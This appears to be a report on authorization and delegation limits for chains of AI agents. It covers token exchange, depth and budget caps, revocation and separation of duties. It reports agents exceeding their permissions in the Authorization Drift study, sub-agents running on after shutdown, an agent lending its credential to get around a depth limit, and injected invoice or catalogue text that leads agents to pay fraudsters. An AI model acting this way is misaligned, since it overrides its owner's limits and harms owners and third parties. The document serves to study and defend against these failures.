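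The theorem also does not cover what agents tell each other. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a design for agents that use other organisations' data, states that its limits on sub-agents restrict what a sub-agent can obtain from the checking system, not what it can learn from its parent. The negotiating agent has no access to the order book, but it will still know last year's flour prices if the sourcing agent includes them in the negotiating agent's instructions.

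That design also changes who decides how far to narrow authority. With macaroons and SPKI, the holder decides, even when the data belongs to someone else, such as a price list that a mill sends to the purchasing agent. *Subjects, Not Authors* lets the data's owner set a maximum for any sub-agent, which the holder can narrow but not widen. The mill could let sub-agents see only the flour prices.

### What OAuth tokens record

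The MCP standard is moving closer to OAuth, a token system in which a program can pass on authority by trading one token for another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how this works. The sourcing agent sends its token to an authorization server (the program that issues tokens), names the service it wants to call, and receives a new token.

The new token can work by impersonation, so that the service cannot tell the agent from the owner, or by delegation, so that it names both. With delegation, a token for the negotiating agent would name the owner as the person it concerns and the negotiating agent as the current actor. The negotiating agent's entry would contain an entry for the sourcing agent, which would in turn contain one for the purchasing agent. Under the standard, these prior actors are "informational only", and the service has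 to base its decision on the main contents of the token and the current actor. A bank that had lost confidence in the sourcing firm could see the firm's name in the token, but refusing the payment for that reason would violate the standard.

The standard lets a program ask for a smaller scope when it exchanges a token. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting scope to reduce abuse, but they don't require it. Whether the negotiating agent gets less authority than the sourcing agent therefore depends on how someone configured the authorization server. Jones and colleagues deliberately left such decisions to each deployment, which was reasonable for services that one company runs. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft for a further standard, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that the existing standard also doesn't define how to preserve and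 validate the path of a delegation from one exchange to the next, and they propose six ways to do it.

### Why sub-agents often get everything

Within a single system, sub-agents often inherit their parent's full authority by default. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. Unless the user changes the settings, an OpenClaw sub-agent gets nearly all the available tools, including the command line, the file system and web browsing. The framework also adds the parent's login profiles as a fallback. A sub-agent that only has to look up a mill's opening hours could therefore delete the bakery's files.

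Developers have understandable reasons for this. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, observe that people value agents for their flexibility, which tempts developers to grant a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Zhou and Zhang add that the plan is often incomplete when authority is passed on. The sourcing agent may discover halfway through that mills want to know how much flour the bakery used last winter. If it can't read the order book, it has to stop and ask, whereas an unnecessary permission causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

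In Surapani and colleagues' example of how this goes wrong, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read, and the sub-agent, which has a valid credential, pays. Muruaga's intersection would have stopped the payment, because "pay" was not among the first agent's actions.

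An agent could instead start with little authority and ask for more when it needs it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends permissions specific to each task, with a fresh check at every sensitive action, especially after a handover or a delay. The sourcing agent would then wait a few seconds for access to the order book, or longer if only the owner can approve the request and she is asleep.

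### Conditions and limits on onward delegation

Besides limiting the scope of authority, a grant can limit when it may be used and by whom. Ibrahim and Li's full delegation has no constraints. Under *conditional delegation*, the agent may act only while certain conditions hold, such as a location or a time of day. *Depth-bounded delegation* lets the authority be passed on at most K more times. With K = 0, the recipient cannot pass it on. If the owner gives her purchasing agent K = 1, it can appoint the sourcing agent, but the sourcing agent cannot appoint the negotiator. SPKI's designers considered a numeric limit like this before settling on a yes-or-no choice about whether the recipient may delegate further.

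In Ibrahim and Li's design, a token can record that one party has delegated to another, but it doesn't determine what the agent may do. A central system adds these records to a live map of who has delegated to whom, and checks the map whenever an agent requests access. The agent gets access if it passes two tests. A path of valid delegations must lead back to a person who has access to the resource herself, and the agent must have an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour so that it can view a design document. The agent loses access when the hour is up or someone removes the session. Under the first test, it would also lose access if Bob did.

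This approach requires a central system that every agent can consult and everyone trusts. A large company can build one, but the bakery, the sourcing firm and the negotiating firm would first have to agree on who runs it.

### Taking authority back

*Revocation* means withdrawing authority before it expires. It is simple with a live map and harder with certificates and tokens, because these work without anyone consulting the issuer. Ellison and colleagues advise issuers to ask how long they could tolerate others acting on a statement the issuer knows to be false. An owner who renews her agent's certificate every day limits that period to one day.

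SPKI also requires a list of cancelled certificates to have validity dates, and a wholesaler without a current list must refuse the order. It rules out undated lists that the issuer sends whenever the need arises, because an attacker could keep a cancelled certificate in use by blocking delivery of the new list. For the most sensitive cases, the wholesaler can ask for a fresh confirmation that applies only to that one decision.

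OAuth token exchange is looser. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new. They acknowledge that passing revocations along may be desirable in some systems, but token exchange doesn't generally do it. If the owner cancels the purchasing agent's token, the negotiating agent's token may keep working until it expires. Expiry dates help only partly because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a token can outlive its task or expire in the middle of it.

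A change may not reach the agents either. Cai and colleagues found that OpenClaw's sub-agents start with a copy of the parent's memory but don't receive later corrections to the parent's memory. If the owner lowers her limit to $350 on Tuesday, a helper that started on Monday may still offer $400. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes sub-agents that keep running, unseen, after someone has shut down the agent that launched them. It proposes passing the stop signal down the chain.

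Cancelling everything below a link isn't always right, though. Suppose the sourcing agent and a separate packaging agent have both appointed the same negotiator, and the owner dismisses the sourcing agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that removes one link in such a network and lets a shared agent keep its access while another independent path still supports it. The negotiator could then keep negotiating the price of bread bags for the packaging agent. *Subjects, Not Authors* describes a blunter approach, in which the whole chain loses access at once when an owner withdraws the agreement that lets others use her data.

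### Agents that go past their limits

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents respect their limits without these controls. Each of its 648 tasks, which cover seven areas, offers a slower way to finish the job within the agent's limits and a tempting shortcut that exceeds them. In one task, the agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact's details. Its software also lets it search the customer's private history and a manager's mailbox, which would make the email better informed but is unauthorized. No attacker tells it to run these searches. Cao and colleagues count a run as *drift* if the agent takes at least one unauthorized action, whether by collecting too much data, using the wrong tool, widening the task or carrying on after it should have stopped.

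They ran 13 models, for a total of 25,207 runs including some with more elaborate agent software. These are six of the models in the basic setup:

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
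| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also drifted the most, but Ministral-3-14B, a fairly small model, completed the largest share of tasks without drifting. Llama-4-Maverick seems compliant mainly because it completed so few tasks. Shortcuts were rarely necessary, since on 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed, at least one run by one of eight models finished without one.

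These rates don't show how often agents drift in ordinary work. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if two trial models used a permission they shouldn't have at least twice in eight combined attempts. One of the trial models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which may partly explain why it tops the table. A person who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. Each run involved a single agent, so the study can't show whether drift accumulates along a chain or whether the next agent catches it. It does show that current models, given a useful permission they shouldn't use, often use it without any attacker's encouragement.

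Attenuation would prevent much of this. In every model, the most common form of task-level drift was collecting too much data, usually early in a run, and an agent without access to the manager's mailbox can't search it. Attenuation does less about an agent that keeps working after finishing its task, because it may be using only permissions it rightly holds. An expiry date or a completion check would suit that case better. Changing the agent's own software did not solve the problem. When Cao and colleagues put Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a framework that plans before acting, drift fell from 61% to 8%, but the success rate in runs without drift also fell, from 94% to 23%.

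### Harm within the scope

Suppose every agent in the bakery's chain stays within its limits. The negotiating agent has access to the supplier mailbox, may read, message and accept, and may use public and business data. It writes to the flour supplier and accepts the early Monday slot before its grant expires, and it cancels nothing. The supplier then moves the rival bakery to the afternoon.

Stricter rules for narrowing the sets of permissions would not catch this, because the sets start from what the owner holds, each step removes something, and the rival's morning delivery was never among them. Muruaga's design explicitly leaves open whether a single authorised action is the right one. The design has even less bearing on the employee's phone number, which the negotiating agent found on a public page with its own firm's browser. The agent used none of the owner's authority, and could have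 stored the number even if the owner had granted it nothing.

Limiting an agent's authority gives outsiders some protection as a side effect. An agent that cannot open the staff rota cannot leak the night baker's number from it. The owner could also add a restriction for someone else's benefit, for example that her agents may not accept a slot another customer is using. But she would then lose the early delivery, and the rival doesn't know that the agents exist and so cannot ask for the rule.

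## Limits on the depth, width and number of delegations

Narrowing an agent's scope limits what each helper may do, but not how many helpers there are. If the purchasing agent may message mills, it can pass that permission to one sourcing agent or to a thousand. A thousand agents could fill the mills' inboxes even if each stayed within its scope. The simplest remedy would be a numerical limit, such as "no more than two steps" or "no more than ten agents".

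*Depth* is the number of delegation steps below the first principal's agent, so the bakery's sourcing agent is at depth 1 and its negotiating agent at depth 2. *Width* is the number of agents that one agent appoints. If every agent appoints w others and this continues for d steps, the total, counting the purchasing agent at the top, is

1 + w + w² + … + wᵈ.

With five appointments per agent, the total grows like this:

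| Depth | Agents on the lowest level | Agents in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 25 | 31 |
| 3 | 125 | 156 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,906 |

A limit on depth alone doesn't keep the total number of agents small. If each agent appoints 62 others, a tree of depth 2 has 3,907 agents, one more than the tree in the last row.

### Why SPKI has no depth number

The designers of SPKI, the 1999 certificate system, disagreed over what a certificate should record about further delegation. Ellison and colleagues describe three camps. One wanted no control over delegation, pointing out that a firm forbidden to delegate can still lend out its secret key or run a service that signs whatever the intended helper sends it. The ban would then fail, and it would also encourage careless handling of keys.

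Another camp wanted a yes-or-no setting for whether a permission could be passed on. In its example, the US Commerce Department lets manufacturers declare cryptographic software exportable. It would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it would forbid them to pass the power on. A third camp wanted a whole number to control how far a permission could spread.

The original design used a number to limit depth, but the group dropped it for two reasons. Nobody could predict the right depth, because a holder may always need one more step, for example to create a temporary key for a laptop. A limit on depth also doesn't restrict width, so it doesn't tightly control how delegations spread.

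The argument about width also counts against the yes-or-no field that the group chose. A certificate marked "yes" limits neither depth nor width, so it controls the spread even less than a number would. But people usually know the answer to a yes-or-no question. The Commerce Department knows that it wants to deal with each manufacturer directly, whereas a bakery owner who writes "3" is probably guessing.

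Ellison and colleagues granted that the case for not controlling delegation had "logical appeal", but they assumed that people would value their keys too much to lend them, or would keep them in hardware that prevents copying. A holder could still sign on someone else's behalf, though they thought a lack of network connectivity might hinder this. That was reasonable in 1999, but an AI agent is usually online and can relay a helper's requests as easily as it sends its own.

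### Getting around a limit

Karp, who has worked on delegation in computer security for decades, revives this argument for AI agents in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, a 2026 guest post for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. He objects that anyone who sets a limit must assume they know how other organisations work. A maximum depth of 3 may suit every current use and then fail when a partner adds a step in which a second system countersigns each request.

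His main example is a database, but it also applies to the bakery's order book. Suppose the sourcing agent can read and change the order book and is already at the maximum depth. It wants a forecasting program, which it only half trusts, to look at last winter's orders. Giving the program read-only access would be the careful choice, but the depth limit forbids another delegation. So the sourcing agent shares its own credential, which also lets the program change orders, and everything the program does is logged as the sourcing agent's work. If the system makes sharing credentials impossible, the agent can relay the program's requests, and the log will be wrong in the same way.

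Karp draws on his years of consulting and offers no measurements. His objection is strongest where agents hold credentials they can lend, as they would between the bakery and the sourcing firm, and weaker where one program controls how agents start other agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sub-agent at the depth limit usually loses the tool for starting others, according to Anthropic, so it has nothing to lend. Even there, an agent with command-line access might be able to start a separate session, whose depth count would restart at zero.

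Karp recommends a stated policy, such as "Please do not delegate", instead of a hard limit. People may break the policy if they give a reason, which the system logs, and the owner of the resource uses the log to see where the policy needs changing. Karp expects most people to comply unless the policy keeps them from doing their job.

That may be true of employees, but there is less reason to expect it of current AI models. In the drift experiments by Cao and colleagues, models often used permissions they shouldn't have, even when a permitted route was available. A log also helps only if someone reads it in time. The owner can review forty unauthorised requests for quotes at the end of the week, but by then the money a helper prepaid for a year of flour may be gone.

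### Caps on human subcontractors

Spain's Law 32/2006 applies something close to Karp's policy to construction, although with a ban as the default. It allows at most three levels of subcontractors below the main contractor on a site. Self-employed workers and firms that mainly supply labour may not subcontract at all. The architects or engineers who direct the site can approve one extra level for reasons such as technical complications or *force majeure*, but must record the reason in a subcontracting book. The law sets no limit on width, so a developer may engage any number of contractors.

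The cap was meant to improve safety. Long chains had let in firms with little organisation of their own, and each level took a share of the money. It is hard to tell from accident figures whether the cap helped, because the Spanish construction industry collapsed in the financial crisis soon after the law took effect.

Norway's 2016 procurement regulations limited subcontracting to two levels below the main contractor for larger public building and cleaning contracts, with exceptions, to combat labour abuses. Italy limited quantity instead of depth. A firm that won a public contract could subcontract at most 30% of it. In the *Vitali* case of 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU procurement law did not allow this. The court accepted that keeping organised crime out of public contracts was a legitimate aim, but found that the Italian rule went further than necessary because it applied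 to every kind of work and every subcontractor, with no assessment of the individual case. The ruling does not make limits on depth unlawful, but it shows the weakness of a fixed limit that applies regardless of who the subcontractors are and what they do.

The Spanish and Norwegian rules count companies, not workers, and a rule for AI agents could do the same. The bakery's chain would then count as three companies, even if the sourcing firm divided its part among twenty agents of its own. This would answer some of Karp's objection, because a countersigning step inside the sourcing firm adds an agent but no company. It would also fit what the owner probably cares about, such as who holds her price ceiling and whom she can sue. But a limit on companies would not stop one company from starting 3,000 agents.

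### Runaway trees and limited attention

Software can also multiply agents by accident. *LCM* (2026), a design for managing what agents keep in their working memory, describes an agent that delegates its entire task to a sub-agent with an identical prompt. The sub-agent does the same, and the chain grows forever without any agent doing the work. A limit of five steps would stop the chain after five handovers.

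*LCM* offers a way to prevent runaway delegation without a numerical limit. Each time a sub-agent delegates, it must pass on strictly less than its own task. A task can't keep shrinking forever, so the chain has to end. *LCM* reports no runaway delegation in its evaluation. The total number of agents can still be large. If an agent has to contact forty mills and every agent splits its list between two helpers until each has one mill, the job takes 79 agents and goes six steps deep. The guarantee that the chain ends also depends on a reliable check that each task has shrunk.

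Cost is also a concern, since every sub-agent makes its own calls to a model. *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, published by Claude Fast, a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code, estimates that work relying heavily on sub-agents uses roughly seven times as many tokens as a single session, but it doesn't explain how it got the figure.

A large tree is also hard for a person to supervise. If the bakery owner spent thirty seconds on each agent's work, she would need about a quarter of an hour for 31 agents and more than 32 hours for 3,906. She also has to be able to stop them. A lower limit would leave fewer sub-agents running after their supervisor has stopped, but the stop signal that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes addresses this problem more directly. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes a command that sends a stop signal to every descendant.

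Management writers call the number of people who report to one supervisor the *span of control*. In 1933, the consultant V. A. Graicunas counted the relationships that a supervisor with n subordinates might have to deal with. He included those with each subordinate alone, those with each possible group, and those between the subordinates themselves, and arrived at

n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1).

For five subordinates this gives 100, and for twenty it gives about 10.5 million. The formula exaggerates the burden, because most of the possible groups never matter. How hard AI sub-agents are to supervise depends largely on whether they can talk to each other. If they report only to the agent that appointed them, twenty sub-agents mean twenty reports. If they can message each other, they may agree on something that the supervisor never sees.

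### How much of an instruction survives

The owner wants flour delivered before six because the night baker, who unlocks the door, leaves at a quarter past. The purchasing agent tells the sourcing agent only "before six on Mondays", and the sourcing agent asks the negotiator for "an early Monday slot". The negotiator gets a good price for a seven o'clock delivery, but by then the baker has left and the door is locked.

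Coding agents lose information in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, an ordinary Claude Code sub-agent starts without its parent's conversation, and the parent passes on only the text of its request. The parent then gets the sub-agent's final message and may summarise it further. In OpenClaw, each level sees only the results of the agents directly below it, and combines them before reporting to the level above.

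Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, put this into a formula. Suppose each step loses a share e of the principal's intent. One step preserves 1 − e, two steps preserve (1 − e)², and k steps preserve (1 − e)ᵏ. The share lost after k steps is therefore

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ.

With e = 0.03, five steps lose 14.1% of the intent and ten steps lose 26.3%.

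They call this a conceptual model, and the 3% is an assumption that heavily affects the result. Five steps lose 4.9% if e is 0.01 and 41% if e is 0.10. The formula also treats every step as equally lossy and leaves out any benefit from delegating, as well as any chance that an agent recovers what an earlier one dropped, for instance by asking the owner why she said six o'clock. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who announced nested sub-agents in Claude Code, described them as a way to "better manage context", according to Claude Fast. A parent agent may be less likely to lose track of the task if a helper reads a hundred pages of server logs and returns one line.

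Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured a related kind of loss. They gave 19 language models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and subtitle files. A model made an edit, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense, and was then told in a fresh session to reverse it. A perfect model would restore the original exactly, so any difference was damage. After each of ten such round trips (20 interactions in total), a program scored how close the document was to the original, with 100 meaning identical.

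The scores make it possible to test the formula's shape. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 94.2 after two interactions, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.9% per interaction, very close to the assumed 3%. If that rate had stayed constant, the score would have been 55 after 20 interactions. The actual score was 73.1. The "formula" columns below extend each model's first score in this way:

| Model | After 2 | After 10, measured | After 10, formula | After 20, measured | After 20, formula |
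|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 85.0 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 74.6 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 62.7 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 64.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 |

The damage accumulates, as the formula predicts, but at a slowing rate, and no single value of e would fit all the results. The slowdown may occur because the edits repeat, and a passage that a model has already garbled has less content left to damage. Early results also don't reliably predict later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were nearly 16 points apart after twenty. The kind of work matters too, since 17 of the 19 models handled Python code without loss.

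In the study, one model repeatedly edits the same document and gets an exact written instruction each time. In a delegation chain, the agents differ and the instruction changes as they rephrase it, so the study tests repetition rather than depth. The results are most relevant to cases such as a draft supply contract that several agents edit in turn. The models in the study now have stronger successors, so current losses may be smaller.

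A depth limit is an indirect way to keep the owner's intent from being lost. Attaching the owner's original message to every request would let the negotiator read "before six" for itself at any depth, although it would also reveal more about the bakery to another firm.

### The limits in three products

Companies that sell coding agents have had to choose numbers anyway. OpenAI's Codex, as described in the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents*, has the most cautious limits. By default, the main agent can start sub-agents but these can't start their own, and at most six agent threads can be open at once. OpenAI advises users to keep this depth limit of 1 unless they specifically need more, because at greater depths a broad instruction can lead to repeated rounds of new agents. It adds that the thread limit doesn't remove the cost and unpredictability of deeper nesting.

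OpenClaw went the other way. The *OpenClaw Changelog* records a default depth of 2 in February 2026, and by September it was 5.

Claude Code's sub-agents couldn't start others until June 2026, when Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026) announced chains of up to five levels, a cap meant to prevent "runaway concurrent trees". Claude Fast reports that Cherny called five a number "to start" with and asked users for their opinion. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic switched nesting off by default and limited the number of sub-agents running at once to 20. By August the default was three levels, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and it was still three in November.

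| Product | Default depth | Default limit on simultaneous agents | Who shares that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | 6 open threads | All open agent threads |
| OpenClaw, October 2026 | 5 | 5 active sub-agents per agent | Each agent has its own |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 running sub-agents | All sub-agents in the session |

These changes support the SPKI group's view that nobody can predict the right depth. In a single summer, one company changed its limit from one level to five, back to one and then to three, for a product it controls completely. The companies can correct a bad guess with an update, and users can change the settings, but a number written into a certificate that many organisations rely on would be harder to revise.

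The last column matters more than the depth. In September, OpenClaw limited the whole system to eight running sub-agents. By October, the limit applied separately to each agent that starts others, and according to OpenClaw's documentation, the lower levels do not share the main session's slots. Five active sub-agents per agent and a depth of 5 give the tree of 3,906 agents in the first table. Few users will come near that number, but the default settings now permit it in principle, whereas the September limit would have let only eight sub-agents run at once.

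Claude Code's limit of 20 is shared, so a deeper tree does not raise it. But it limits only how many agents run at once. If each sub-agent finished in two minutes, 20 slots would allow 600 sub-agents an hour. Sessions that use the ultracode setting are exempt. For jobs with dozens or hundreds of agents, Anthropic offers a separate tool in which a script coordinates them.

Anthropic also notes that its Opus 5 model delegates more readily than earlier ones. Developers can tell the model not to delegate, but Anthropic says this only steers it and advises them to set the limits as well, which the software enforces whatever the model decides. A cap is therefore useful in practice even if nobody can justify the exact number. A fixed limit of three levels will sometimes be wrong, but it stays the same when a model delegates more readily.

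### One budget for the whole tree

If the concern is money, it makes sense to limit spending directly, but the limit has to apply to the total, because limits on single actions can fail even without delegation. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a procurement agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. Text planted in a vendor's catalogue leads it to treat a competitor's quotes as unavailable, and it overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review. Each order is within the limit, but together they could come to two million rupees.

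A *delegation budget* is a set of limits on what a whole chain may spend or do. Muruaga's version has six, covering the depth of the chain, the total damage that misuse could cause, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the combining of different domains, and the cost of computing. A trusted program sets the limits at the start of a session and tracks usage, and the agents can't negotiate them. A tree that stays shallow can still reach the limit on irreversible effects.

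The hard part is dividing a budget among *siblings*, meaning agents that the same agent has appointed. Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $100 of its $400 for the week, and it now appoints five sourcing agents to buy from different mills. There are several ways to limit them:

| Rule | What each sourcing agent may spend | Most the bakery can spend, including the first $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets a fresh copy of the $400 ceiling | $400 | $2,100 |
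| Each gets the ceiling minus what the parent had spent | $300 | $1,600 |
| The parent divides the remaining $300 equally | $60 | $400 |
| All draw on one shared pool of $300 | Up to $300, if the others spend nothing | $400 |

Subtracting past spending doesn't help much, because each sourcing agent's count leaves out what the other four spend later. Muruaga's theorem about reach concerns a single chain, from the owner down to one agent, so all five chains would satisfy it while the bakery spent $1,600. Copying the ceiling is worse with more levels. If each of the five agents appointed five more, and all 25 got a fresh $400 ceiling, those 25 could spend $10,000 in total. With a shared pool, the maximum remains $400 at any depth and width.

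The program in charge of a pool must keep a single running balance. If two sourcing agents check the balance at the same moment, both find $300 and each may spend it. The program must therefore handle requests one at a time, or deduct the money before it lets a payment through. Fixed shares avoid this problem because no agent has to keep track of the others. But the agents can't combine their shares, so money can go unused. If the cheapest mill has a minimum order of $180, none of the five agents with $60 each can buy from it, even though the bakery has $300 left.

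*AESP* (2026), a proposed system for payments by AI agents, uses both methods. It reserves a sub-agent's limit from what remains of the parent's budget and also charges everything the sub-agent spends to the parent, so the whole tree can never spend more than the top agent's limit. *AESP* also sets a default maximum depth of five, but the spending guarantee doesn't depend on it. A person must sign for each new sub-agent, which keeps the tree small but brings back the stream of approval requests that delegation is supposed to avoid.

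Claude Code has no spending limit by default, but users can set one that all the agents share. Before July 2026, sub-agents working in the background could continue after spending reached the limit. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude now can't start new sub-agents once the limit is reached, and those still running stop. The final cost can still slightly exceed the limit. The limit covers only the cost of running the models, so it would not stop an agent from ordering too much flour.

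When the agents belong to several firms, the owner needs someone who can see all the spending. Her bank could do this for payments from her account, and could refuse anything beyond $400 a week, whichever agent asked. Nobody is in a similar position to count irreversible acts, because the sourcing firm can't see what the negotiating firm signs, and neither firm has much reason to report such acts to the bakery.

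It is also unclear whether a sub-agent's violations should count against the agent that hired it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) considers organisations that allow their agents a certain total amount of rule-breaking, and finds no settled way to count violations by sub-agents. Suppose the negotiating agent reveals the owner's price ceiling to the mill. If this counts against the purchasing agent, one careless negotiator could use up the purchasing agent's allowance and delay the week's flour. If it doesn't, the purchasing agent can keep hiring careless negotiators without any violations on its own record.

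## Limits on the kinds and combinations of delegation

A cap on the number of agents treats them all alike, but three agents whose jobs fit together badly can do more harm than twenty that only ask mills for quotes. Suppose the bakery owner splits bill payment among three agents. The first reads invoices and drafts payment orders. The second checks each order against the delivery notes and a list of suppliers' account numbers. The third submits approved orders to the bank. The drafter can't move money, the checker can't write an order, and the submitter can send only what the checker has approved.

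An invoice arrives that looks like the flour mill's but has a different account number. The drafter copies the number into an order for $375. The validator notices the mismatch and asks the drafter about it. The drafter rereads the invoice and replies that the mill has changed banks. The validator accepts this, the submitter sees a validated order, and $375 goes to a fraudster. No agent exceeds its permissions. The check fails because the validator's only evidence that the mill changed banks comes from the agent it is checking.

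Dividing the job like this is an old safeguard called *separation of duties*, under which nobody can complete a sensitive task alone. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces it to accounting and cites Microsoft guidance that gives an example from finance, in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The safeguard works only while the agents judge independently. If they take each other's word, or if one intruder controls all three, the owner is paying for three agents that give no more protection than one.

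*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) makes the same point with two versions of a bank transfer that have the same number of components, so counting them would not distinguish the two. In one version, a single organisation controls the agent, the approval rules, the credentials and the ledger, so it can make the transfer alone. In the other, a separate organisation controls the final step, so the first can still propose and authorise a transfer but can't post it.

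### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes the problem by describing what an agent can do as a set of capabilities and rules of the form "whoever has all of these also gets that". The *closure* of a set, written cl, is everything an agent can reach by applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

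The proof needs only three capabilities. In the bakery, let u₁ be changing a payee's account number, u₂ paying whoever is on the list, and f sending the mill's money to a stranger, which is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

An agent that can only edit the list is safe on its own, and so is one that can only pay, but together they can reach the unsafe outcome f. Two agents that each pass a safety check can therefore be unsafe in combination.

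A graph of pairwise links can't represent this, because an arrow from u to v means that u alone is enough to get v. An arrow from u₁ to f would wrongly imply that the agent that only edits the list can reach f, and an arrow from u₂ to f would wrongly imply the same of the agent that only pays. With neither arrow, the graph shows no way to reach f at all. In larger graphs too, any path to f starts at a single capability, so an agent with that capability could follow the path alone. One can add an artificial node for "has both u₁ and u₂", as Spera acknowledges, but whoever draws the graph must already know that the pair is dangerous.

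Checking every pair of agents isn't enough either. In the payment example, the drafter and validator can produce an approved order but can't submit it, the drafter and submitter lack an approval, and the validator and submitter have no order to send. Each pair is safe, but all three together can pay a fraudster. With 20 capabilities there are 190 pairs, 1,140 trios and more than a million possible sets of all sizes.

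Spera shows that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include some *minimal unsafe set*, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one capability is removed. Once someone has listed these sets, checking a new group is quick. Listing them all can take very long, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities. If a fraud takes ten steps and there are two ways to do each, there are 1,024 minimal unsafe sets.

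He concedes that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. His claim that better component design cannot fix the failure is too strong for this example. If the paying agent refused any account number changed within the past week until the owner confirmed it by phone, editing and paying together would no longer enable theft. But someone would have to anticipate the combination to design that check.

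Spera found such joint dependencies, in which a step needs several earlier ones together, in 42.6% of 900 records of agents using several tools. The records came from two public benchmarks. Most of these dependencies are presumably innocent, such as booking a flight once the price and the visa are settled, and the figure doesn't measure how many combinations are dangerous. But a ban on all combinations of capabilities isn't workable, because a large share of ordinary work depends on them.

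One could instead examine the whole group at once. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) observes that a system of agents is itself just a bigger agent. Somebody could examine the owner's three payment agents this way, but nobody has access to all the parts of the chain across three firms.

Agents can cause harm in combination even when none of them uses a forbidden capability. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) considers financial agents that each treat applicants the same if the agent estimates their risk to be the same. Every agent can pass its own check while approval rates across the portfolio differ between groups by more than the rules allow. Rejected applicants would find nothing wrong in any single agent's records.

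### Can a right ever reach the wrong party?

In the 1970s, computer scientists asked whether one could predict where permissions would end up. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, a command might let X give Y the right to read a file if X owns it.

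The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right in a cell that did not have it. A yes answer isn't necessarily bad, since owners share files on purpose. To make the answer useful, we first remove the parties we trust, then ask whether the rest could spread the right among themselves.

Tripunitara and Li give a small example in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Alice owns a file but has no right to read it. The only command that grants the right to read a file requires the granter to own the file and already have that right. Nobody can read any file at the start, so nobody can ever gain the right to read one. By contrast, anyone can become an owner by creating a file.

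Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. They built a system of rights that imitates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject in the table, its symbol becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and ownership rights between subjects record the order of the cells. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. A particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can tell for every system whether the right will leak.

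One can still prove a particular system safe, as in Alice's case. Researchers also found restrictions under which a program can always determine whether a system is safe. Harrison and colleagues proved the first few results in the table, and Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* summarises later ones.

| Restriction | What it forbids | Can a program always answer the safety question? |
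|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No |
| One change per command | Creating a file and becoming its owner in one step | Yes |
| No creation | Appointing new agents or adding files | Yes, but probably too slowly for large systems |
| No deletion | Withdrawing a right or removing an agent | No |
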